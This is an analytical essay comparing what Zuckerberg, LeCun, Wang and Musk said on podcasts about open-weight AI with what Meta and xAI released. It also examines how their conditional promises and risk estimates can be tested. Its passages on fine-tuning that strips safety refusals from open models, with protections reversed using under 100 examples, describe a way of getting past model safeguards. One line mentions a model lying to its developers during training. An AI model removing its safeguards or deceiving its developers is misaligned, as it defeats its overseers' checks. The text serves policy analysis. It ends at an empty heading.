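# What Meta's and xAI's leaders said on podcasts about open weights and AI risk, and what their companies did

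## Open weights, the four speakers and how a statement can be tested

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began releasing its Llama language models this way in July 2023, and Elon Musk's company xAI has done the same with some versions of its chatbot Grok. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models private. The choice reflects a disagreement about how dangerous AI is, which four men have argued about for hours on podcasts: Mark Zuckerberg, Yann LeCun and Alexandr Wang for Meta, and Musk for xAI. Meanwhile, their companies decided what to publish one model at a time. It is hard to compare the men's remarks with these decisions because many of the remarks are conditional or give probabilities.

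### What a company hands over

A language model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that a computer combines with a user's text to work out a reply. The largest Llama 3 model of 2024 had 405 billion of them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and sells or gives access through an app or a programming interface. It can monitor how people use the model, filter requests, ban accounts, fix a fault for everyone at once, or shut the model down.

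The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risk, describes a scale of openness. It starts with models that nobody outside the developer can use, followed by models that customers can query or even retrain on the developer's servers. Next are models whose weights anyone can download, and finally models released with their training data and code as well. Models in the last two groups have open weights, because users can keep their own copy of the weights.

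Anyone with the weights can run the model without sending private data to anyone else, study how it works internally, and fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). A law firm might fine-tune a model for legal drafting, or a university might do so for a language that no large company serves. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so most of these users could not have built one themselves.

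The same file raises two safety problems. The first is that nobody can recall it. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but copies remain on other machines. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Meta gave the first Llama only to researchers who applied for it, that the full model leaked within weeks, and that Meta then sent takedown requests to sites that carried it, with little success. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open release "one-directional", meaning that a company that waits can still open its model later, but a company that has opened its model cannot close it.

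The other problem is that users can remove the safeguards. If a safeguard is a separate filter, the user can choose not to run it. If the developer trained the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, more training can undo the refusals. Researchers have tried to build models that resist such retraining, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in a November 2025 update, cited work that reversed these protections with fewer than 100 examples. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg* episode of April 2024, Dwarkesh Patel raised the problem with Zuckerberg, who agreed that people acting in bad faith would try to strip out the protections.

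How much this separates open from closed models is debatable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the same attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through a paid service. That is a fair objection to the view that closed models are safe, though a provider that finds such abuse can still cut off the customer. Tse and colleagues add that retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so the danger there comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this prevents harmful fine-tuning about ten times as effectively as defences that developers add afterwards, though it may reduce useful abilities.

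"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights", but the speakers often use it for both. The Open Source Initiative, which coined the term, reserves it for software whose licence meets set conditions. The organisation's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* explains that such a licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of use. Llama 2's licence restricted companies with more than 700 million monthly users, a clause aimed at Meta's largest competitors. Anyone else could download the weights, so the model was open-weight but not open source. The organisation repeated the complaint about Llama 3 in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. Zuckerberg defended the clause in a second Dwarkesh Podcast interview, also titled *Mark Zuckerberg*, in April 2025, arguing that a company that spends billions on a model may reasonably ask the largest companies to talk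 to it before they resell the result.

### Who the speakers are, and who decides

Zuckerberg co-founded Facebook in 2004 and runs Meta as chief executive and controlling shareholder. A Fortune headline that ran alongside Kahn's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026) put his holding at 13% of the company and 61% of the votes. In Goldman's account of the Llama 2 decision in 2023, Zuckerberg had the final say. Meta's leaders argued in weekly calls. Some executives worried about lawsuits if somebody used the model for hacking, and about how to charge later for something the company had given away. Zuckerberg heard them out and then, as LeCun recalled, said, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

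LeCun was on the winning side of that argument, but he did not make the decision. Zuckerberg hired him from New York University in 2013 to run the company's research laboratory, FAIR, and LeCun's first question was whether Facebook would publish its work. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025 to start his own company. His podcast remarks are good evidence of what Meta's scientists believed, but they were a reliable guide to what Meta would release only as long as Zuckerberg agreed with him.

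Alexandr Wang founded the data-labelling company Scale AI in 2016, at 19. He became Meta's first chief AI officer in June 2025, according to the company's official biography, *Alexandr Wang*. He joined as part of a deal that gave Meta 49% of Scale, and he leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the Muse models that followed Llama. More than 200 researchers report to him directly, according to the editors' summary in Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), a Chinese version of one of his interviews. Wang is therefore well placed to know what the models can do, and he often explains Meta's release decisions in public. It is less clear whether he makes those decisions, and Zuckerberg can overrule him.

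Musk has the same kind of authority at xAI, which he founded in 2023 and leads. He had earlier co-founded OpenAI, which began as an open-source laboratory.

Most of their interviews took place around a product launch. Zuckerberg's April 2024 conversation came out on the day Meta released Llama 3. Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* appeared on launch day for Muse, a personal AI agent. Wang gave his first interview about the new models, Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*, a month after Muse Spark came out. Even the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, which opens with the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, came only a few days after xAI announced Grok. At such times, a speaker has a strong incentive to praise the company's current release policy.

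| Date | Speaker | Programme | Relevant subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Musk | Lex Fridman Podcast, no. 400 | War, politics, AI |
| March 2024 | LeCun | Lex Fridman Podcast, no. 416 | Open models, limits of language models |
| April 2024 | Zuckerberg | Dwarkesh Podcast | Llama 3, when Meta might stop opening models |
| February 2025 | Musk | The Joe Rogan Experience | Odds of catastrophe, among much else |
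| April 2025 | Zuckerberg | Dwarkesh Podcast | Llama 4, its licence, Chinese competitors |
| February 2026 | Musk | Dwarkesh Podcast | xAI's plans |
| May 2026 | Wang | Core Memory, no. 71 | Muse Spark, his first year at Meta |
| September 2026 | Zuckerberg | Sources | Muse, AI in the hands of a few laboratories |
| October 2026 | Wang | Interview with David Senra | How Meta built Muse |

### Testing a promise that has a condition

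Testing a statement against later events means asking what it ruled out, whether anyone could observe the condition it depended on, what happened afterward, and whether another cause would explain the event just as well.

In April 2024, Zuckerberg set a safety condition that was roughly "If a model is unsafe to open, we will not open it". There are four possible cases, because a model is either safe or unsafe to open, and the company either opens it or does not.

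| | Company opens the model | Company keeps it closed |
|---|---|---|
| Model is safe to open | Consistent with the promise | Consistent with the promise |
| Model is unsafe to open | Breaks the promise | Keeps the promise |

A company breaks this promise only by opening an unsafe model. Keeping a safe model closed does not break it, because the promise covers only unsafe models. It is easy to mistake the promise for a much stronger one, "we will open our models unless they are unsafe", which a company would break by keeping a safe model closed. Zuckerberg did not make the stronger promise on that occasion; he told Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything.

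The top row also means that if Meta was right that its Llama models were safe to publish, its years of publishing them are no evidence of whether it would hold back a dangerous one. That promise can first be tested when a model is dangerous enough for it to apply.

Other remarks are easier or harder to test. In April 2025 Zuckerberg described Meta's practice as "We build what we want, and then we open-source it." He attached no condition, so a single closed flagship model counts against that description, whatever the reason for closing it. By September 2026 he was less specific. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* quotes him as "much more worried" about a few laboratories or people controlling such capable AI. A company can act on that worry by giving everyone an app while keeping the weights private, so the remark predicts very little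 about open release.

The trigger in Zuckerberg's condition was whether Meta felt a release would be irresponsible, which nobody outside Meta can observe. Fortune (2025) wrote that he had left himself "some wiggle room". An observable trigger needs a threshold that the company publishes in advance and a test result to compare with it. Tse and colleagues found that nobody had yet worked out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

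The test also has to cover fine-tuning, because a model that refuses every dangerous request in the laboratory may stop refusing after an afternoon of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of an open model. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it made adversarially fine-tuned versions and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. Outsiders can dispute that specific claim, although OpenAI ran the assessment itself.

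The line between models that are safe to open and those that aren't can also move. People often judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. By that measure, the same model may be unsafe to open in spring and safe by autumn because a competitor has since published one as strong. A company that closes a model and opens it later may therefore be following its rule, or it may have dropped the rule and given a reason that sounds acceptable. Small additions to risk can also add up over a series of releases, even if each looked acceptable at the time.

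It is easier to prove that a company broke a promise to withhold dangerous models than to prove that it kept one. If a company publishes a dangerous model, outsiders can download it, retrain it and demonstrate the danger, although by then the release can't be undone. Outsiders can't examine the weights of a model that the company keeps closed, so they must largely take its word that the model was dangerous.

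Muse Spark, which Meta released as a closed model in April 2026, shows the difficulty. Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* reports that Wang told Bloomberg in June early training had triggered "some high risk areas", particularly biological ones. Taken at face value, this fits the bottom row of the table, and Meta kept its promise. But Wang was describing early training, so his remarks don't establish how dangerous the finished model was, and he gave the explanation after the decision. Zuckerberg had also said in 2024 that Meta would open costly models as long as doing so helped the company, so Meta would have closed Muse Spark as well if it had simply stopped seeing the benefit.

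The likelihood ratio measures how much an event favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the event under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. If, to use invented numbers, a real safety concern and a purely commercial motive each made it 90% likely that Meta would close the model, the ratio would be 1 and the closure would not favour either explanation. Both motives may also have been at work. Decisions are more informative when safety and profit favour different choices. If Meta kept back a dangerous model that it stood to gain from opening, that would be strong evidence that the safety condition constrains it. Keeping back a harmless model with commercial value would suggest a commercial motive, though Meta would not have broken its promise. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September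 2026 that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 but had not decided about the stronger 1.3. A decision to withhold 1.3 would be hard to interpret, because the stronger model is likely to be both more dangerous and more valuable to keep closed.

### What a probability leaves open

Musk's best-known statements about AI are probability estimates, such as a 20% chance of disaster. Such an estimate isn't enough to establish that he should stop building AI, or anything else about what he should do.

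Whether a 20% chance of disaster justifies building advanced AI depends on how bad the disaster would be. Let a good future with advanced AI score 1, a future without it 0, and a disaster −L, where L measures how bad the disaster is relative to how good the good future is. In the first case, the speaker could prevent advanced AI altogether by not building it. Building then has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2L, which is above zero only when L is less than 4. Someone who sets L at 3 goes ahead, because the expected value is 0.2, while someone who accepts the same 20% but sets L at 10 stops, because it is −1.2. Most people would probably set L for human extinction far above 4, but that is a moral premise they have to add to the probability.

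Now suppose that other companies will build advanced AI anyway. Staying out no longer scores 0, because the AI that the others build carries its own 20% risk. If the speaker thinks a careful new company would lower the risk to 18%, joining is better. If the speaker thinks another competitor would speed up the race and raise the risk to 22%, staying out is better. Both results hold for any L, however terrible the disaster. The choice depends on how joining would change the risk, which the headline figure doesn't measure.

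The odds a person gives also don't determine their policy on weights. Someone who puts the odds at 20% has a reason to publish weights if they mainly fear that one company or government will control AI, and a reason not to if they mainly fear terrorists with an AI biology assistant. So neither opening nor closing Grok would contradict the figure.

Later events can hardly refute the 20% figure either, since it implies an 80% chance that no disaster comes. Weather forecasters can show that it rains on about a fifth of the days they mark at 20%, but nobody will have a long series of AI catastrophes to count. The premises that a speaker adds to the number are easier to check. If Musk holds that xAI's presence makes the outcome safer, xAI's safety rules, test results and incidents all bear on whether he is right.

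## Zuckerberg's conditions for ending open releases, 2024 and 2025

Zuckerberg set out both of his conditions for open release in a Dwarkesh Podcast episode published on 18 April 2024. Meta released the two smaller Llama 3 models that day and was still training the largest. He gave the safety condition 37 minutes into the episode and the commercial one almost half an hour later, in reply to a different question.

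### The safety condition

Zuckerberg first mentioned stopping open releases unprompted, while answering Patel's question about whether the development of AI was as significant as the evolution of humans. He called that tricky and said that intelligence seemed to be separable from consciousness and agency, which would make AI a very valuable tool. He added that nobody should be dogmatic about developing something so hard to predict, and that Meta had to consider each release separately. He favoured open source and expected it to benefit both outside developers and Meta, but he had not committed to releasing everything. He said Meta would keep a model closed if "some qualitative change" in its abilities made the company feel that opening it was irresponsible.

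Patel asked Zuckerberg what change in Llama 4 or Llama 5 would give him pause. Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract. He said that any product can behave badly, and that this is acceptable as long as the company can mitigate it. For example, Meta had spent a lot of time making sure that Llama 2 did not help people commit violent acts. His concern was therefore harms that Meta could not mitigate once a model had shown them. He was thinking of content moderation on Meta's social networks, where the company had sorted harmful conduct into 18 or 19 categories and built AI systems to detect it. He expected to develop more of a taxonomy for AI models over time.

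Meta can moderate Facebook because it runs the service, but it has no such control over published copies of Llama. Patel objected that users could undo the safeguards. He imagined a future model that could look at a Petri dish and explain why a smallpox sample had failed to grow, though he thought the models of 2024 were very far from that. Zuckerberg agreed that this was an issue, then turned to the danger of one institution holding much stronger AI than everyone else. When Patel pressed him on bioweapons, Zuckerberg suggested leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training. He also granted that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody had other AI to counter them.

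His concession narrows what can count as mitigation for an open model, because a safeguard that users can remove hardly qualifies. The remaining mitigations are leaving material out of the training data and outside defences such as vaccines and patched software. By that standard, Llama 2 already had harms that Meta could not mitigate, since anyone could retrain the model to help with violence. Releasing it openly was still defensible if a Llama 2 without safeguards could do little damage. But then the decision depends on how much harm a model can do once its safeguards are gone, which is close to the question Patel had originally asked and Zuckerberg had not answered.

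Patel also asked about a model that lied to its developers during training. Zuckerberg said that he mostly saw hallucination, in which a model makes false statements without aiming to deceive, and that he worried more about people using AI to spread misinformation. He said Meta would consider what its staff and outside researchers observed and what it could mitigate, then "make our assessment" about opening the model. He was optimistic that Meta could open its models for the foreseeable future. When Patel asked a few minutes later whether models with better architectures would be open too, Zuckerberg said yes, subject to the same questions.

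In The Verge's *Q&A*, from the same week, Zuckerberg said Meta could not decide to open a particular model until it had finished training and gone through the company's safety processes. He did not think anything Meta or its competitors were working on for the next year came close to an existential risk. The one ability he thought Meta might hold back was image generation, because he was unsure that opening it was a good idea in an election year. So the safety condition could keep a model closed over ordinary harms, at least when they were politically sensitive, as well as over weapons and runaway AI.

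### The commercial condition

An hour into the podcast, Patel asked Zuckerberg whether Meta would open a $10 billion model if it were totally safe and its evaluators had been able to fine-tune it. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. Patel doubted that giving away $10 billion of research would help Meta, and Zuckerberg replied that the company would have to evaluate that as time went on. Since Patel had stipulated that the model was safe, Zuckerberg was setting a second condition, independent of safety, under which Meta might close a model it considered perfectly safe.

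Zuckerberg said that Meta tends to open its infrastructure but not its products. It has never published Instagram's code, but it published its server, network switch and data centre designs through the Open Compute Project. Other companies adopted the designs, suppliers made them in volume, and the lower prices saved Meta billions of dollars. Outside developers might do something similar for Llama by finding cheaper ways to run it. Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over time, perhaps $100 billion or more, and saving 10% of $100 billion would pay for Patel's hypothetical model.

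Meta wanted a model for its own apps and would have spent the $10 billion anyway, so that comparison is a little misleading. Opening the model makes sense if the savings and outside improvements are worth more than the advantage Meta gives its competitors. Zuckerberg thought that advantage was small, especially if other competitive models were available. His argument is good for a company that is level with its rivals or behind them, but it gets weaker if the company takes the lead.

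He also resented gatekeepers. Apple had blocked features that Meta wanted to launch, and he did not want a handful of AI companies to have the same power over what Meta built. Training its own model would protect Meta from this just as well if the model stayed private. The case for publishing the weights depends on his further claim that other developers did not want gatekeepers either, and that Meta would gain from what they built on Llama.

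Zuckerberg said the decision to release a model openly would be "trickier" if the model became "more of the product itself", because Meta would then be turning its own product into a commodity. In 2024, a competitor who copied Llama still lacked Instagram, WhatsApp and their users. But if people came to Meta for the model, a competitor with the weights would have much of what Meta was offering. Zuckerberg didn't think Meta was in that position. He hoped Meta would get a share of the revenue when cloud companies resold Llama, but didn't know whether it would be significant.

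A few minutes earlier, Zuckerberg had made fun of people who expected Meta to change its mind. He said that Romans before the emperor Augustus thought of peace as a short rest before the next attack, and that many investors thought of open source the same way, as the period before Meta made its models proprietary. In his view, they could not see how openness creates many winners. But his answer about the $10 billion model described circumstances in which Meta would do what those investors expected.

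Outsiders can track the commercial condition more easily than the safety one. Even without knowing Meta's internal calculations, they can see whether it charges for access to a model, whether that model leads the field, and whether people can already download a comparable one.

### Patel's request for written thresholds

Near the end of the interview, Patel said he wished Meta had a framework, like those of other AI laboratories, that named a concrete finding that would rule out open release, or perhaps any deployment. Meta could then prepare for that finding, and everyone else would know what to expect.

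Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk, but said Meta was focusing on harms it already saw, such as a model helping someone commit fraud or violence. He guessed that these more mundane harms would remain the main ones for the next generation of models, and maybe the one after that, and he did not want to neglect them. Patel replied, "Meta's a big company. You can handle both," but then asked whether Meta's open-source projects had done more for the world than its social networks, so Zuckerberg did not have to respond.

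Patel was right about this, since writing down a threshold would have taken very little away from the work on fraud. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg* (2024), a commentary by a writer sceptical of open weights, complained that Zuckerberg "kept dodging" the subject, presumably because he did not believe that dangerous capabilities would arrive. Mowshowitz considered the two smaller Llama 3 models safe enough to open and thought Llama 4 would probably be fine too, though he was less confident. He suspected that he and Zuckerberg might roughly agree on which abilities would make a model unwise to open, and saw that as all the more reason to spell out the threshold. When Meta later opened the 405-billion-parameter version, he wrote in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* that he expected its direct impact to be positive. His larger worry was that Meta's actions and rhetoric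 would make it harder to stop open releases once models did become dangerous.

The most basic gap in Zuckerberg's condition is that it includes no way to measure a "qualitative change". The change could be in a model's ability to plan an attack, copy itself to other computers or deceive its testers, and each would need a different test. Meta would also have needed a threshold for ruling out release. If it had tested how far a model without safeguards helps biology students grow a pathogen, for example, the threshold could have been a doubling of the share of students who succeed. Without a number, managers could disagree about whether a result was alarming or tolerable just when the company wanted to launch.

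Meta would also judge its own models, and in practice the judge was Zuckerberg, who had the final say on Llama 2. Part of his case for openness was that many people outside Meta study the models, but most of them get the weights only when Meta publishes them. Their findings can therefore inform the decision about the next model, but come too late for the one they studied.

Zuckerberg also set no date for writing a rule. His guess about mundane harms suggests roughly when Meta might need one. Llama 3 came nine months after Llama 2. At that pace, Llama 5 would have arrived in late 2025 and Llama 6 in mid-2026, and one of them would have been the first generation his guess did not cover. Meta later wrote a framework.

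Leaving the condition vague has some merit, because a threshold written in April 2024 might have turned out to measure the wrong thing. Patel had said earlier in the conversation that keeping one's options open seemed reasonable. In some futures, open models prevent a dictatorship, and in others they help China overtake the United States. Still, a company can revise a written threshold, and outsiders can then see the change and ask why.

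A careful listener could have forecast Meta's next few releases from this interview. Zuckerberg hoped to release the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 later that year, and an open Llama 4 was also very likely because he expected only mundane harms from it. After that, Meta might close a model because it was dangerous or because it had become the product, but the listener could not have predicted which would happen first, or when. The interview gave no good grounds to expect Meta to keep opening its best models indefinitely.

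### The second interview, April 2025

When Zuckerberg returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast a year later, Meta had released two Llama 4 models and was working on a third, Behemoth, with more than 2 trillion parameters. He described Behemoth as Meta's first model roughly at the frontier and wondered how an average developer could use anything so large, perhaps by distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it). He did not restate the safety condition under which Meta might keep a model closed, and Patel did not ask him to.

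When Patel asked whether the Llama licence was too onerous, Zuckerberg mentioned the safety of open models mainly as a past debate. He recalled that people in the industry had once wondered whether open models could be safe, trustworthy and competitive, and he credited Meta's teams with much of the work of answering them. Besides its limit on very large companies, the licence required developers to put "built with Llama" on their applications and to begin the name of any model they trained with Llama with "Llama". Zuckerberg did not find the licence onerous. He said Meta would have to re-evaluate its strategy if other open models became good enough that developers avoided Llama because of its terms, but so far he had heard the complaint more from open-source purists than from companies.

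He talked about security at some length, but he described a danger to people who use other countries' models. For example, a model with ties to a foreign government might write code with hidden flaws that that government's intelligence agencies could exploit later. Patel had raised a different problem in 2024, when he asked what a malicious user could do with a model that Meta had published.

Earlier, just after the exchange about the licence, Patel had suggested that Meta might not need to keep building with Llama, since there were so many good open models. Zuckerberg said that Meta wanted control over its own models. He also worried that other companies might not keep theirs open. He thought some had published weights only because Meta had pushed the industry that way, and he could not tell whether they were committed or just dabbling. He compared the situation to Google's Android, which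 began as the open-source option and became more closed. He said the rivals had already shown their "revealed preference" by choosing to keep their models closed before open models took off.

This is a sensible way to judge both Meta's rivals and Meta itself. The company had opened Llama while its best models were behind the leading closed ones and while it made little money from selling access to them. We can infer what Meta preferred in that position, but not what it would do with a leading model that customers would pay for, because it had never had one. A listener who accepted the comparison with Android had to consider that Llama might become less open too.

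In 2024 Zuckerberg had said that the decision about open releases would become harder if the model became more of the product, and by 2025 he was describing the business in close to those terms. He expected Meta to offer a premium service alongside its free one, and thought customers would pay thousands of dollars, or even hundreds of thousands, for AI software engineers. He also said that Meta had to design a model first and then see what it could build from the model's abilities, because people ultimately want to use the best model. Neither he nor his interviewer connected these remarks with the commercial condition.

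Zuckerberg's view of AI's abilities had also changed. In 2024 he had said that a runaway increase in intelligence was not particularly likely. By 2025 he found "pretty compelling" the idea that automated programmers and AI researchers could greatly speed up AI development, although he still expected power supplies and construction to slow it down. By his own account, then, the kind of change that might trigger the safety condition was closer than a year before. When Patel asked how governments should approach AI, Zuckerberg talked about content moderation. He said he had deferred too much to the media and to officials, and that Meta needed to own its decisions. He wasn't discussing model releases, but nothing in his answer suggests that he wanted an outside judge for those decisions either.

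Ben Thompson questioned Zuckerberg more directly about the economics in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, recorded the day before Meta's conference for Llama developers. When Thompson asked what Meta gained financially from opening Llama, Zuckerberg replied that the decision to open it was "downstream from the decision to build it". Meta built the model because its own services needed one. He then described four opportunities: automated advertising, better recommendations, AI agents that talk to a business's customers, and new products such as the Meta AI assistant. None of these requires Meta to publish any weights, so its main reasons for building Llama would remain if it closed the model. Zuckerberg also said that a new paid service for running Llama would stay small, with prices near cost, because Meta earned more by using its chips to rank posts and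 advertisements. Meta therefore had no large model-selling business to protect in April 2025, and openness still cost it little.

Taken literally, Zuckerberg's remarks that April implied that Meta would open Behemoth and its successors, possibly under a looser licence. A more careful forecast would have been that Meta was very likely to open its next small models, but less likely to open a model that led the field and that people would pay to use. Zuckerberg still had a reason to continue open releases, because he feared that other companies would stop if Meta did. Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model.

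Zuckerberg had brought up the safety condition himself in 2024, so his silence about it a year later is weak evidence that it was less on his mind. But Patel had not asked anything that called for it, and the silence does not show that Zuckerberg had dropped the condition. Three months later, he wrote in a blog post that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be careful*.

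### What press accounts kept and dropped

In 2024, The Decoder's *Why Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg is willing to give away* covered the commercial argument well, including the warning about a model that becomes the product. But it described Zuckerberg as willing to open a $10 billion model if it passed safety tests and benefited everyone involved. The safety tests were part of Patel's hypothetical, and Zuckerberg had made the release depend on whether it helped Meta. The summary therefore made his promise sound more generous than it was. The article also left out Patel's request for thresholds.

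Coverage of the 2025 interview was mostly about loneliness. Zuckerberg had said that the average American has fewer than three friends and would like about 15, and that AI companions might help. SFist's *Mark Zuckerberg Gets Roasted for Saying the Average American Has Fewer Than* (2025) noted that this remark was getting more attention than the rest of the interview. Marcus's *Mark Zuckerberg says don't worry about loneliness epidemic* (2025) discussed AI friends and did not mention open release. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* highlighted his forecast that AI would write most of the code for Meta's AI projects within 12 to 18 months. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends* gave open models half a sentence and accused Patel of asking "layup questions". That criticism is fair of how the 2025 interview handled the dangers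 of open release, but not of the 2024 interview, in which Patel raised the subject repeatedly.

Nolan referred to the 2024 podcast in a July 2025 article for Fortune, but mentioned only the safety condition. She wrote that most laboratories also have a commercial reason to keep their models private but that Meta was different, and quoted Zuckerberg's 2024 claim that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue. She left out his explanation, on the same podcast, of how that could change. Her readers had good reason to expect that if Meta ever closed a model, it would be for safety.

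## Zuckerberg's case that open weights are safer

Zuckerberg's two conditions describe when Meta might keep a model closed. Since 2024 he has also argued that publishing weights makes the world safer, a much bolder claim than saying Llama is too weak to do much harm. If he is right, withholding a powerful model creates risks too, and a company deciding whether to make a risky release should consider them.

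Zuckerberg made the case to Patel in April 2024 and again that July in a public letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, released with the largest Llama 3 model. He returned to it on Patel's podcast in 2025, in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, and on the Sources podcast a month later. Heath (2026), who hosts Sources, reported in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* that the essay came out when it did because Meta believed it was close to having much stronger models and Zuckerberg wanted people to know his values first.

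### One actor with far stronger AI

Zuckerberg agreed that users could strip out Llama's safeguards, but told Patel that a future concentration of AI could be as dangerous as wide access to it. He reasoned that strong AI will matter for both wealth and security, so anyone who got far ahead, such as a hostile government or an untrustworthy company, could harm everyone else. He argued that a good open model would keep AI capabilities more evenly spread if it became the standard and, in many ways, the leader.

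Many opponents of open weights would accept all of this argument except the last step. Publishing a model helps those who are behind but doesn't slow down whoever is ahead, so openness levels the field only if the open model is close to the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. The gap has narrowed, as Zuckerberg hoped, though much of that progress came from Chinese developers.

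Zuckerberg accepts in the essay that a lead of a few months could still be decisive once AI can improve itself. He writes that a self-improving system might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity. A laboratory with a fraction of the world's computing power could then outweigh everyone else combined. Published weights would be little help against it, because other people would lack the computing power to keep up. Zuckerberg proposes that Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies build enough capacity to stay competitive at self-improvement while using most of it for ordinary people's goals. Heath called this a proposal to outbuild the race. It would also leave most of the capacity with a few very large companies, even though it is meant to prevent concentration.

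Zuckerberg illustrates the general point in the essay by arguing that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. The example works because a good defence lawyer offsets a good prosecutor, and a judge enforces the result. Giving everyone a pathogen would not protect anyone from other people's pathogens. Wide access balances power only if the tool helps victims about as much as it helps attackers, so his argument depends heavily on his claims about defence.

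His comparison has also become less even-handed. In 2024 he described the two dangers as potentially equal. By August 2026 he was writing that "the most dangerous scenario" would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however much they talked about responsibility. In September he told Heath that some laboratories were training more advanced models without releasing them, and called this "quite dangerous". That wording comes from The Next Web; the episode's page on Sources lists only his disagreement with rivals who keep their most powerful models to themselves. He named no company, though Heath mentioned Anthropic and OpenAI in a follow-up question.

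The complaint covers only models that nobody outside a laboratory can use, so it doesn't apply to Muse Spark or to the models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to the public. Zuckerberg told Heath that not everything Meta does is open source. The practical remedy he was promoting that week was a personal agent for everyone, running on Meta's computers.

Such an agent gives its users much less independence than a file of weights would, and it protects them poorly if Meta itself is untrustworthy. Competition would help, since users could move to another provider. Zuckerberg also wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, and he announced that independent directors would approve Meta's criteria for releasing models. Heath considered this a meaningful check but pointed out that Zuckerberg's shares let him effectively choose the board. A critic at Tech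 Policy Press agreed with the essay's warning about trusting an absolute power but contrasted it with Zuckerberg's own record of running Meta.

### The hacker with two years' advance knowledge

Zuckerberg told Patel that concentrated AI worried him because a very intelligent AI might find security holes that nobody else knew about. He compared it to someone who travels back a year or two with a list of the holes found since, and who could then break into almost any system. He said that open-source software had been a large part of how society dealt with such holes, because many people inspect the code, and banks, hospitals and governments can all install a fix once someone writes it. He expected widely deployed AI to harden the world's systems in a similar way.

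In the July 2024 letter, he argued that open models should be much safer against unintended harm because outsiders can scrutinise them, as they do with open-source software, and that anyone can test them for dangerous abilities.

The comparison with software is weakest when it comes to fixing flaws. A programmer can read source code and find the faulty line, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers whose effects researchers can only partly trace. The incentives also differ, because a bank wants to patch its system, while someone who uses Llama to write malware doesn't want an update that makes the model refuse. Outside scrutiny can protect honest users, but it can't repair the copies that malicious users hold.

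The idea that open models help defenders secure other software has better support. A company can use one on its own machines to examine code it would never send to a provider, and no provider can refuse the request. In the essay, Zuckerberg says Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident. He expects the advantage to become decisive once AI can verify that most of the world's code is secure.

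The time traveller story is also about who gets the knowledge first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model can find a flaw that exists on a million machines. Once the owners know of the flaw, they patch half of the machines that are still vulnerable every 30 days. Attackers with the same model need five days to build an attack.

| Who gets the model first | Share of machines still vulnerable when attacks begin |
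|---|---|
| Attackers, before defenders have started | 100% |
| Everyone on the same day | about 89% |
| Defenders, 120 days ahead | about 6% |

The middle row shows the result of releasing the model openly on the first day. This is a little better than letting a criminal or hostile government have the model first, and much worse than giving defenders four months alone with it. How much the results differ depends on how fast owners patch their machines. If they fixed half their machines every day, a simultaneous release would leave only about 3% exposed.

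Zuckerberg answered this in the 2024 letter by arguing that closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies are skilled, the weights fit on a thumb drive and most technology companies could not prevent the theft. A closed model might then end up with a hostile state while universities and small firms went without. The argument is serious if theft is likely, but it applies only to governments with good spies. An ordinary criminal gang can download open weights but can't steal closed ones from a well-guarded laboratory.

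By 2026 Zuckerberg wanted some defenders to get new models before the public did. In the essay he proposed that laboratories give the government unfinished versions, along with engineers, so that officials could patch critical systems before release. He even accepted that the government might need a period of advantage in using the most advanced systems. This change is sensible, but a company can do all of it with a closed model, and releasing the weights publicly would end the government's advantage.

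### Stronger defenders and weaker attackers

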